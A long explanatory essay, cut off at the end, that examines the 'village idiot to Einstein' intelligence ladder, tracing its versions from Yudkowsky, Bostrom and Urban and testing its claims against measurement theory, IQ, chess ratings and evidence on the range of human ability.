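# The intelligence ladder from village idiot to Einstein: what the image claims and how well it holds up

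## The image, its main versions and the claims it makes

The line from village idiot to Einstein is a diagram that recurs in writing about the future of artificial intelligence. It places minds on one axis, from less to more intelligent. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then the least and most able humans, very close together. The line then continues for a long stretch with no animal or person on it, where future machines might stand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, published the diagram in May 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the blogger Tim Urban brought it to a much larger audience in 2015. A ladder image is any diagram or metaphor that sets animals, humans and AI on one such line. "Village idiot" is an old insult for a person of low intelligence, used here only as Yudkowsky's label for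 a point on his line.

Two terms describe intelligence further up the ladder. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities on any task, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), which adds that academics have reached no consensus on what would qualify. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea predates the term. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an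 "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Bostrom's definition depends on how many domains a system outperforms people in, whereas a ladder image has a single axis. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) plots two imaginary systems on a wheel of 20 domains, with a circle marking human performance. The superintelligence lies outside the circle in 17 domains. The other system, which the paper calls a savant, lies outside it in two, much as a pocket calculator far outperforms people only at arithmetic. The savant has no obvious place on a single line.

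### Three lines in one essay

Yudkowsky's essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, contains three diagrams. One, the everyday line, has only a village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky often drew it in lectures on the intelligence explosion to show his audience how they already pictured intelligence. He thought the picture parochial because people deal socially only with other people, and so mistake the range from village idiot to Einstein for the whole scale.

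His replacement, the long line, adds a mouse and a chimp. All four labels sit near the left end, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues to the right with no further label. The long line includes the ranges below and above humans, which the everyday line left out.

Yudkowsky placed the two humans close together because Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likened to engine tweaks, but he wrote that the "brain-design-distance" between the two men is nothing like that between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. He added that a chimp could not tell the two men apart, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either.

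The remaining diagram came from an observation by Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI. Some academics who discuss transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings by technology, seemed to him to have an evenly spaced line in mind, with seven labels: mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein. This line has two steps from mouse to village idiot and four from village idiot to Einstein. It also places Einstein above the transhuman, so a technologically enhanced person would still fall short of him. Yudkowsky used the line to show that someone can include animals on the scale and still have the parochial habit of treating Einstein as the landmark at the top.

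None of the three lines has units or a time axis. On the long line, the gap between chimp and village idiot is visibly wider than the gap between village idiot and Einstein, but Yudkowsky gave no number for either gap and no way for someone else to measure them. No AI appears among the labels, and nothing is shown moving along the lines. Yudkowsky drew them when lecturing on the intelligence explosion, but the diagrams contain no forecast, and the essay gives no date for human-level AI and no estimate of how long research would take to get from one label to the next. In its last pages, Yudkowsky turned to ambition and argued that a person who takes Einstein as the ideal will ask too little of himself.

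### Hofstadter's objection

Yudkowsky showed the long line in public before he wrote the essay, at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines smarter than people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that it seemed wrong to him and that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Hofstadter was one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, and Yudkowsky recalls being speechless. He does not say why Hofstadter objected.

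Two years later, Yudkowsky replied that the two of them had grown up with different ideas of what belonged at the right end of the line. At twelve he had learned of the Jupiter Brain, a computer as big as a planet, and he expected to find something like that there. He added other examples from science fiction, including Douglas Adams's computer Deep Thought, which starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before its data banks are connected. Yudkowsky admitted that this was generalising from fictional evidence, which he himself classes as a fallacy. He still defended reading science fiction, arguing that it helps people imagine a world outside their own era. He pointed out that the universe is 13.7 billion years old and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about a hundred thousand years.

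Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky argues, without using fiction, that a mind made for research ought to be able to do much better than a human one. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and they are poorly suited to research. He compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever built entirely out of Jello. Trillions of synapses have to fire for a person to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes to have, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, and no human comes near that number.

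These arguments concern how far the line extends to the right of Einstein, and Hofstadter may have been talking about something else. A line long enough to include a planet-sized computer puts every living thing, including the mouse and Einstein, near the left end, so the gap between two humans looks small compared with the empty stretch to their right. But the line's length can't settle whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein or to the chimp. The essay's only argument on that question is anatomical, and it works only if distance on the line means difference in brain design. Someone who took distance to mean difference in what the two men could work out for themselves could accept everything the essay says about the cerebellum and still agree with Hofstadter.

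### Bostrom and Urban add time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the two human labels but compared the gap between them with the gap above Einstein. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, reports that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky on page 70 in saying that Einstein is probably closer to a village idiot than to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's own text had compared the human gap with the gap down to the chimp. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a web essay of 2011, compares it with the gap between village idiot and mouse, which makes the claim easier to defend. The essay also gives a reason for treating the human level as an accident, which is that evolution reached it under limits such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a primate's birth canal, neither of which applies to a machine.

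Bostrom also gave the comparison a new job. The question in this part of his book is how fast AI would move once it came near the human level, and Brundage reports the formula that Bostrom used for it:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance, the denominator, is how hard the system is to improve, and beliefs about the line affect estimates of it. A person who pictures Einstein as enormously far from the village idiot will expect AI researchers to need enormous labour to get from one to the other. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes this argument explicitly. It calls a scale with a mouse at the far left and Einstein at the far right "naïvely anthropocentric", cites Yudkowsky, and warns that people who hold to such a scale will drastically overestimate recalcitrance.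 Bostrom concluded cautiously in the book that a slow takeoff, a gradual passage from human level to superintelligence, "cannot be excluded", and he asked readers to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

Bostrom was less guarded in his 2015 TED talk, an excerpt of which was published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He said most people have the everyday line in mind, though he now put the physicist Ed Witten at the right end with Einstein. He then presented the long line as a story in which AI starts at zero intelligence and, after many years of really hard work, can find its way through a cluttered environment as well as a mouse. Many more years and a lot of investment bring it to the level of a chimpanzee, and still more years to that of the village idiot. "And, a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten." Bostrom compared this progress to a train that does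 not stop at Humanville station and is likely to "swoosh right by".

The labels are the same as in 2008, but the spacing between them now means something different. Yudkowsky had justified the short gap between the two humans by what their brains have in common. In the talk, the short gap represents a short time, and the long gaps below it represent years of research. The excerpt contains no argument for treating similarity between brains as a measure of time.

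Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), whose first part appeared on his blog Wait But Why on 22 January 2015, supplied a mechanism for climbing the ladder. In a passage that Kottke quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), an AI at the level of the village idiot works to improve its own intelligence and reaches perhaps Einstein's level. Its greater intelligence makes the next improvement easier and larger, and the leaps keep growing and come faster. This is the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965, with Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein as its first landmarks. Urban also turned the line into a staircase, with humans some way below the top, to argue that people could never understand a machine two steps above them. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a blogger's recommendation of the series, quotes the staircase passage.

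Urban's version spread widely. Guan (2015) recommended the series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Urban's blog.

### Four claims

The versions differ because the image carries four separate claims, and each writer needed a different selection of them.

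- The order claim is that all minds can be ranked on one line from less to more intelligent.
- The narrowness claim is that the distance from the least to the most able human is small beside the distances below and above.
- The room claim is that minds far above the best human are possible.
- The speed claim is that AI, once near the bottom of the human range, will pass the top soon after.

| Version | Order | Narrowness | Room | Speed |
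|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday line (2008) | humans only | no | no | no |
| Long line (2008) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Even line (2008) | yes | no | line continues past Einstein | no |
| *Plenty of Room Above Us* | yes | yes, beside the gap down to the mouse | yes | yes, in passing |
| Bostrom's book, as Brundage reports it | yes | yes, beside the gap up to superintelligence | yes | a serious possibility |
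| Bostrom's talk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Urban | yes | yes, about one leap wide | yes | yes, by self-improvement |

Writers can accept some of these claims without the others. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains a slow takeoff with an imaginary extended IQ scale, on which a rat scores 10, a chimp 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The page includes a warning in capital letters that IQ does not work like this, and the figures are meant only to illustrate gradual progress. The figures fit the order claim but contradict the narrowness claim, because the village idiot is 50 points above the rat and 140 points below Einstein.

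*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts the image's ordering of intelligences but not its implication of rapid progress. It describes human intelligence as a point, or more accurately a probability distribution, on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and it expects AI to teach us that human intelligence is nothing special. Yudkowsky would agree with this, but the paper uses it to argue against a rapid takeoff. It argues that if the human level is nothing special, there is no reason to think progress will suddenly accelerate when a machine passes it.

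That objection applies more directly to Urban's version than to Bostrom's talk, because the speed claim can be argued in two ways. The first relies on self-improvement: an AI that gets better at improving itself could cross even a wide human range quickly, so the spacing of the labels hardly matters. The second relies on the spacing alone. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI progress, describes this second argument. It holds that all humans have basically the same design and that imperceptible changes lead from the dullest to the sharpest, so the human band must be very narrow in the space of possible intelligence. AI development will therefore probably cross it "in a blink", without spending years at the stage of being employable but not promotion material. The post accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects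 the argument.

The order claim also has critics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's argument against the common assumption that AI advances in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence to superintelligence. She describes savant systems that surpass people in some narrow applications but remain far below them in others.

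The claim that the human range is narrow requires more than a ranking, because it compares the sizes of gaps. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers used such a comparison to define "AI++", an AI that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts the term and notes that it would require a rigorously defined scale of intelligence, which it expects to be achievable.

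## What distance along the line could mean

Only some scales let us compare the sizes of gaps. The usual account of which ones do comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement means assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

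An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale also makes the gaps comparable, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. The only changes that preserve it are multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a constant (x′ = ax + b). Its zero is a convention, so it is meaningless to say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C. The ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, has a true zero, so "twice as long" stays true in any unit.

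Building an interval scale requires a procedure for checking that two gaps are equal. Stevens notes that people did this for temperature by marking off equal volumes of expansion. Unlike the order claim, the narrowness claim requires such a procedure.

### A change of numbers that reverses the answer

Suppose a mouse scores 1, a chimp 10, the least able human 100 and Einstein 200. These scores are invented, and the other two rows of the table are calculated from them.

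| | Mouse | Chimp | Least able human | Einstein | Chimp-to-human gap | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 100 |
| Score × 2 + 50 | 52 | 70 | 250 | 450 | 180 | 200 |
| Base-10 logarithm of score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the gap between the two humans is larger than the gap between the chimp and the least able human, which supports Hofstadter. Doubling every score and adding 50 doubles both gaps, so the human gap is still larger. Taking logarithms keeps all four in the same order but makes the human gap less than a third of the gap between the chimp and the least able human, which supports Yudkowsky.

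A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the first row shows how many points one mind is ahead of another, and the last row shows how many times higher its score is. The least able human has ten times the chimp's score, while Einstein has only twice the least able human's. Which rows are valid depends on the kind of scale. Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. If the scores form a ratio scale, both rows are valid, and the person drawing the line has to say which comparison it shows. On an interval scale, only the first row is valid. On an ordinal scale, the sizes of the gaps have no meaning in either row.

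The ladder images have no units, so they are ordinal as drawn. By Stevens's quick test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values. Squaring the invented scores would keep the mouse, the chimp and the two humans in the same order, and readers couldn't tell from the drawings that anyone had done it.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's classification since he published it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, which they argue ignores both the early criticisms and later work on data analysis. Stevens himself wrote that, strictly, nobody should calculate averages from ordinal scores, but that psychologists do so and often get fruitful results. The reversal in the table is arithmetic, so it holds however that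 dispute ends. It doesn't imply that minds can't be measured. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter on fifty years of work on the problem, rejects the conclusion that no sound psychological measurement is possible. But anyone who says the human range is narrow still has to explain what makes two gaps equal.

### IQ cannot supply the unit

IQ already gives people numbers that could mark their places on the line, but those numbers are based on rank. A modern IQ test compares a person's raw score with those of a large sample of people of the same age. The publisher converts the person's rank in the sample into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, and about one person in 44 scores that high or higher.

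Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and that they can do so without defining zero intelligence. He was still unsure in 1959. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table from that year, which lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, because the even spacing of IQ points comes from the bell curve that the publisher imposed on the ranks. Nobody has checked that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

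Even if IQ were a true interval scale, twice the IQ would not mean twice the intelligence, because an IQ of zero is just 100 points below average and does not represent a mind with no intelligence. If a publisher instead set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, two people with IQs of 70 and 140 would score 300 and 767, and the second score would be more than two and a half times the first. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score −2 and 2.67, and the ratio would be negative. All three versions contain the same information about the two people.

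Another problem with using IQ to test the narrowness claim is that its unit is the spread of human scores. If the differences in ability between people shrank to a tenth of their present size and the test could still rank them, the publisher would still scale the scores to a standard deviation of 15. IQ can therefore show where a person stands among other people, but not how large the differences between people are compared with the gap between people and chimps. The extended IQ scale with a rat at 10 and Einstein at 200 doesn't supply this comparison, because no test publisher has a sample that would put a rat at 10.

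### Four candidate units

People arguing about the ladder use at least four different distances, often without saying which. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument uses design distance, which is how much two minds differ in structure. Design distance has no agreed unit. Counting genes, brain regions or lines of program code would give different totals, and a simple count would treat a trivial difference the same as a vital one.

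Performance distance is how much two minds differ in results on a stated task. It depends on the task and on what the tester counts. If one computer is twice as fast as another, it can extract twice as many square roots in an hour, but it may forecast the weather only a day or two further ahead. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a similar problem with people. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. But it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten, or how search time would change with IQ.

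The choice of task can also determine the answer in advance. A list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics is made up of problems that have defeated nearly everyone, so nearly every human scores zero on it, as a chimp does. The few who solve one would make the human range look enormous, however narrow it was.

A performance measure can have a proper unit and still give odd distances. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's coding ability by how long people need for the tasks it can handle. This length of time is called the system's "horizon". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, includes one interpretation of it. A system has a horizon of one day if an employer would do better to use it for tasks much shorter than a day and to hire a person for tasks much longer than that. On that reading, a system that did better than people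 at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so it would be infinitely far from any present system, even if the remaining improvement took only a few years.

Development time is the calendar time that AI research takes to get from one level of performance to another. Bostrom used this measure in his talk. Time has a ratio scale, so ten years is twice as long as five, but development time depends on the research as well as on the two levels. More money or faster chips can shorten the time from village idiot to Einstein without changing the difference in intelligence between them.

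The remaining candidate is the odds that one mind will beat another, a measure that applies only to contests. Chess players have used a scale based on these odds for decades.

A narrow range in one of these units does not imply a narrow range in the others. Two copies of a chess program that differ only in how many moves ahead they search have almost the same design, yet one may beat the other nearly every time. Two programs with very different designs may play equally well. A small design change may also take researchers decades to find.

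### Chess measured in several ways

Chess has a well-defined result and a numerical rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, that covers weak amateurs and world champions alike. The system predicts the score of player A against player B from their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, or odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that controls how quickly ratings change. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. If the expected-score formula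 fits the results, the ratings form an interval scale with no true zero.

Magnus Carlsen had the highest rating of any human player in December 2026, at 2,804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), a report on that month's list from FIDE, the international chess federation. The world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2,710 before his title match, 26th in the world, and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was rated 2,782. Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026) gives both ratings. The rating formula predicts that a player with Sindarov's 72-point lead will score about 8.4 points in a 14-game match. That prediction is an average, and single matches can differ from it. In 2016 Carlsen had an 81-point lead over Sergey Karjakin but needed a tie-break to beat him.

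We can compare the human range with the gap above it by assuming round ratings of 800 for a novice, 1,600 for a club player and 3,600 for the best chess program. Only Carlsen's rating of 2,804 is official.

Average error per move is another way to measure play. An analyst uses a strong engine to judge how much worse each move was than the best one available, in hundredths of a pawn. In another set of invented figures, chosen to show how this measure behaves, the average error is 200 for the novice, 80 for the club player, 15 for Carlsen and 3 for the engine.

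| Measure | Novice to club player | Club player to Carlsen | Carlsen to engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 800 | 1,204 | 796 |
| Increase in odds against the novice (to 1) | 99 | about 102,000 | about 9.9 million |
| Fall in average error per move | 120 | 65 | 12 |

The range from novice to Carlsen is about two and a half times as wide as the gap from Carlsen to the engine when measured by rating, and about fifteen times as wide when measured by average error. Measured by odds, the gap from Carlsen to the engine is nearly a hundred times as wide as the range from novice to Carlsen. Ratings and odds predict the same results, since a rating difference is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. The reversal in the invented scores for mouse, chimp and human therefore also occurs with chess ratings, which people use every day.

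The club player's position on the line also depends on the measure. He is closer to the novice by rating but closer to Carlsen by average error. Someone who says that Carlsen is a thousand times as far above an ordinary player as the ordinary player is above a poor one must have something like the odds in mind, because in rating points the ordinary player and the poor one would have to be about one point apart.

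Average error can't fall below zero, which is perfect play. With the figures assumed here, no engine could be more than 15 units better than Carlsen. The measure also depends on how difficult the positions are and on which engine evaluates the moves, since an engine tends to rate its own moves highly.

Human and engine ratings are hard to compare because human ratings come mostly from games between humans, and engine ratings from games between engines. The formula determines rating differences only among players connected by a chain of games, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not contradict any result in the engine pool. Games between humans and engines could link the pools, but a player who loses nearly all of them provides little information about how much stronger the engine is. At a gap of 796 points, Carlsen would expect about one point from a hundred games. The 796-point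 gap in the table is right only if the two pools share a zero, and it could easily be wrong by hundreds of points.

Mice and chimps have no chess ratings, so chess can't show how the human range compares with the gap down to a chimp. The closest substitute for either animal is a player who chooses legal moves at random, and the opposite extreme is a player who never makes a mistake. Both ratings depend on very rare results. If the random player drew one game in a thousand against the novice and lost the rest, the formula would put it 1,320 points below the novice, at −520. Ratings can be negative because the zero is a convention. If Carlsen did equally badly against the perfect player, perfect play would have a rating of 4,124. If the weaker player instead drew one game in a hundred, each gap would shrink to 920 points.

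In both cases the human range of 2,004 points would be wider than the gap on either side. On these assumptions, a line of chess ratings looks more like the everyday line than the long one, but this comparison applies the formula to rating differences so large that few games exist to check it.

The size of the human range in chess also differs between the other two units. Carlsen and the novice have the same brain anatomy, so the range is tiny in design distance, and the engine is far from both of them. The range was wide in development time, since chess programs took decades to get from weak amateur level to champion level.

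### The human range as a unit

Some forecasters have tried to avoid an outside unit by using the gap between two humans as the unit. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, did this in its December 2025 model. The model counts an AI as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Chalmers's AI++ has the same form, but with a mouse in place of the professional.

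AI Futures Project explains how to measure the gaps. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the relevant population, for instance from parallel Earths. Find the percentile that the AI would occupy among them at the task. Then use the bell curve to convert the percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median, s. The AI qualifies when

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median))

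The median is zero by definition, so the AI has to be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human. If the best human is one in a thousand, at 3.1 standard deviations, the AI must reach 9.3. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ would score that high, and far fewer than 10²⁰ people have ever lived.

The unit gets larger as the population grows. The best of a million people is at about 4.75 standard deviations, which would raise the requirement from 9.3 to more than 14. AI Futures Project standardises the comparison by defining the "median professional" as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained professionally for the task. That makes the requirement more consistent between professions, but it also means that the distance is measured from a hypothetical person.

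The definition also assumes that standard deviations are the right units for ability. A percentile gives only a rank, and the even spacing comes from fitting ranks to a bell curve, as with IQ. The choice of units matters a good deal in the group's own model, which includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The group assumes that a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplied taste by 3.7 again, an AI at 9.3 would have about 50 times the median. The gap between the AI and the best human would then be twice the gap between the best human and the median in standard deviations, but about 17 times that gap in research taste. The model includes upper limits on taste that would reduce this last figure. A survey with twelve responses gives weak support for a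 constant multiplier within the human range, but no survey of people can show whether the multiplier stays constant beyond the best human.

A third assumption is that the tasks leave room for improvement. If one person in a hundred gets a perfect result, an AI with a perfect result cannot rank above those people, so it cannot reach the required percentile. The words "virtually all" allow for some tasks of this kind, but how many is unclear.

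The group's more recent forecasts focus on milestones that don't require this arithmetic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both definitions depend only on which of two performers does better, so an ordinal scale is enough.

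## How wide the human range is

The usual argument for a narrow human range starts from anatomy:

1. All human brains have the same parts.
2. One person's brain differs from another's only by small adjustments to those parts.
3. Small differences in design produce small differences in ability.
4. So the most and least able humans are close together in ability.

The first two premises come from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*. He never states the third, but without it we can't use a fact about brains to place two people on a scale of intelligence.

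### From similar brains to similar abilities

A chimpanzee's brain also has every part that Yudkowsky named, so sharing those parts doesn't show that two minds are close together. If it did, the chimp would belong right beside the two humans, but the long line places it far from them. The argument therefore depends on how little human brains differ in size, structure and wiring.

Human brains differ in size more than one might expect. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, cites a sample of 46 American men of European descent whose brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the largest brain was 43% bigger than the smallest.

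Brain size is a poor guide to test scores, however. Brain-scan studies usually find a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.4 between volume and scores, and the largest studies tend towards the lower figure. A correlation of 0 would mean that size doesn't help predict scores, and 1 would mean that it predicts them perfectly. At 0.25, a person whose brain is two standard deviations larger than average has an expected IQ only half a standard deviation above average, or 107.5. Squaring that correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in scores is associated with variation in size.

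In the nineteenth century, the French anatomist Pierre Broca found that men's brains weighed about 10% more than women's on average. He mistakenly inferred that men were more intelligent, though he had no test of intelligence. *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France* reports that once tests existed, Lewis Terman found slightly higher IQs among girls from 5 to 13, with boys ahead only at 14, and David Wechsler found no significant difference in adults' total scores. Critics have objected that both men left out tests on which women did badly, which weakens this evidence against Broca.

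Marian Diamond in 1985 and Sandra Witelson in 1999 both concluded that Einstein's parietal lobes, which deal with sensory information and spatial orientation, were anatomically unique, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Einstein's Brain*. Diamond counted cells, while Witelson studied the brain's overall shape. The anthropologist Dean Falk later examined a fuller set of photographs. In Scientific American's *The Secrets of Einstein's Brain*, she describes his prefrontal cortices as extraordinary, and the magazine reports that his cortex differs from an average person's much more than researchers had thought.

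These findings are hard to interpret because the researchers knew whose brain it was, and anyone who examines a single brain closely enough will probably find something unusual. Even if the unusual features helped Einstein with physics, they are differences in the shape and make-up of parts that everyone has, so Yudkowsky could count them as engine tweaks.

The weakest step is inferring small differences in ability from small differences in design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes an extreme case where this inference fails. A brain-dead person often has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy person, but their abilities are as far apart as possible.

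Restricting the argument to healthy people doesn't fix it, because healthy runners also have bodies of nearly identical design, yet the fastest run a mile at about four times the speed of mediocre ones, according to AI Impacts. Similar performance can also come from brains that work differently. Scientific American's *High-Aptitude Minds* reports research by Richard Haier suggesting that men and women get similar IQ results using different brain regions. Anatomy therefore doesn't show how wide the human range is, and the only way to find out is to measure people's performance.

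### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts concludes that, on tasks people care about, the range of human performance is large compared with the space below it. On most tasks, the human range extends to the bottom, because a person in a coma can do almost nothing. AI Impacts also has the impression, though no data to support it, that people are spread along the whole range from complete incapacity to world champion, with no gap between a few severely disabled people and everyone else.

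The more useful evidence concerns people who work or study in the same field:

- In research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.
- Programmers may differ in productivity by a factor of ten, though AI Impacts notes that researchers dispute this.
- In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100.
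- Some pupils have to work ten times harder than others to pass their high-school classes.

Most Putnam entrants are probably above average at mathematics, since people who are bad at it rarely enter. The full human range should therefore be wider than the range among entrants.

AI Impacts infers from multiples like these that the range from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. The reasoning works if output is measured in units with a true zero. If a mediocre researcher has an output of 1 and a top researcher has an output of 10, the gap between them is 9, while nobody can be more than 1 below the mediocre researcher. Comparing ratios gives a different answer, because the mediocre researcher produces infinitely many times as much as someone who produces nothing.

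The Putnam scores on the list depend heavily on how hard the problems are, since nearly everyone would get some marks on an easier paper. The figure for schoolwork is more informative, because it compares the effort that different people need to reach the same standard.

AI Impacts also compares intelligence with other human traits. The fastest sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and people's heights commonly vary by a factor of about 1.5. AI Impacts treats these figures as weak support for expecting a wide range in thinking too. They seem to add little, since a factor of two is far below the tenfold differences in the laboratories. Its remaining evidence is that programs for chess and similar games took decades to get from beginner to champion.

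The article's caveats limit its conclusion a good deal. AI Impacts doesn't know how common tenfold differences are, or how much they come from general cognitive ability as opposed to learning, non-cognitive skills such as persistence, or several separate abilities that don't correlate with each other.

### Wechsler's small ratios

David Wechsler, whose name is on the most widely used IQ tests for adults, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion decades earlier. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he collected about ninety sets of measurements of human bodies and abilities, from samples of about 200 people to 96,239 American soldiers. For each measure, he ranked people and divided the larger value by the smaller for the 2nd and 999th in every thousand, leaving out the most extreme person at each end to reduce the effect of errors.

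The psychologist William Stephenson listed some of the results in a review that shares the book's title:

| Measure | Ratio between the 2nd and 999th person in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (substitution test) | 3.81 |

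Wechsler inferred that people differ much less than they usually believe. He had once suggested that the ratio never exceeds 2.718, the mathematical constant *e*, but the ratio for hard learning is well above that. Ratios tend to be larger for more complex abilities.

Some of these ratios mean little because their scales have no true zero. Body temperature would have a ratio below 1.01 if Wechsler had measured it from absolute zero. The ratio for IQ has the same weakness. The ratios for height, weight and the time taken to sort a pack of cards are more meaningful because those scales have true zeros.

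The method also leaves out the people the ladder image is about. People like Einstein, or those who can solve a famous open problem in mathematics, are much rarer than one in a thousand. Wechsler's ratios describe the range of ability in a large school, and the full human range extends further at both ends.

Stephenson accepted Wechsler's small ratios for bodies but thought he would have found much larger ones for minds if he had looked at other mental tests. About 400 applicants a year took an intelligence test for entry to University College London, and Stephenson put the scores near the bottom and top at 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The test had a time limit for each question. The slowest candidates rarely finished one in time, while the best answered 400 or more in two hours. Stephenson argued that a longer test with more questions would increase the difference, and that the ratio depends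 entirely on the unit chosen.

### How small differences multiply

Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in what the two produce. His ratios are therefore compatible with some scientists achieving far more than others.

The physicist William Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics. In his 1957 paper *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ far less in simpler acts, such as running a mile or speaking as many words as possible in a minute.

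A blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, sets out one of his explanations. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

- think of a good problem;
- work on it;
- recognise a worthwhile result;
- decide when to stop and write up;
- write adequately;
- profit from criticism;
- submit the paper to a journal;
- persist with any changes the journal wants.

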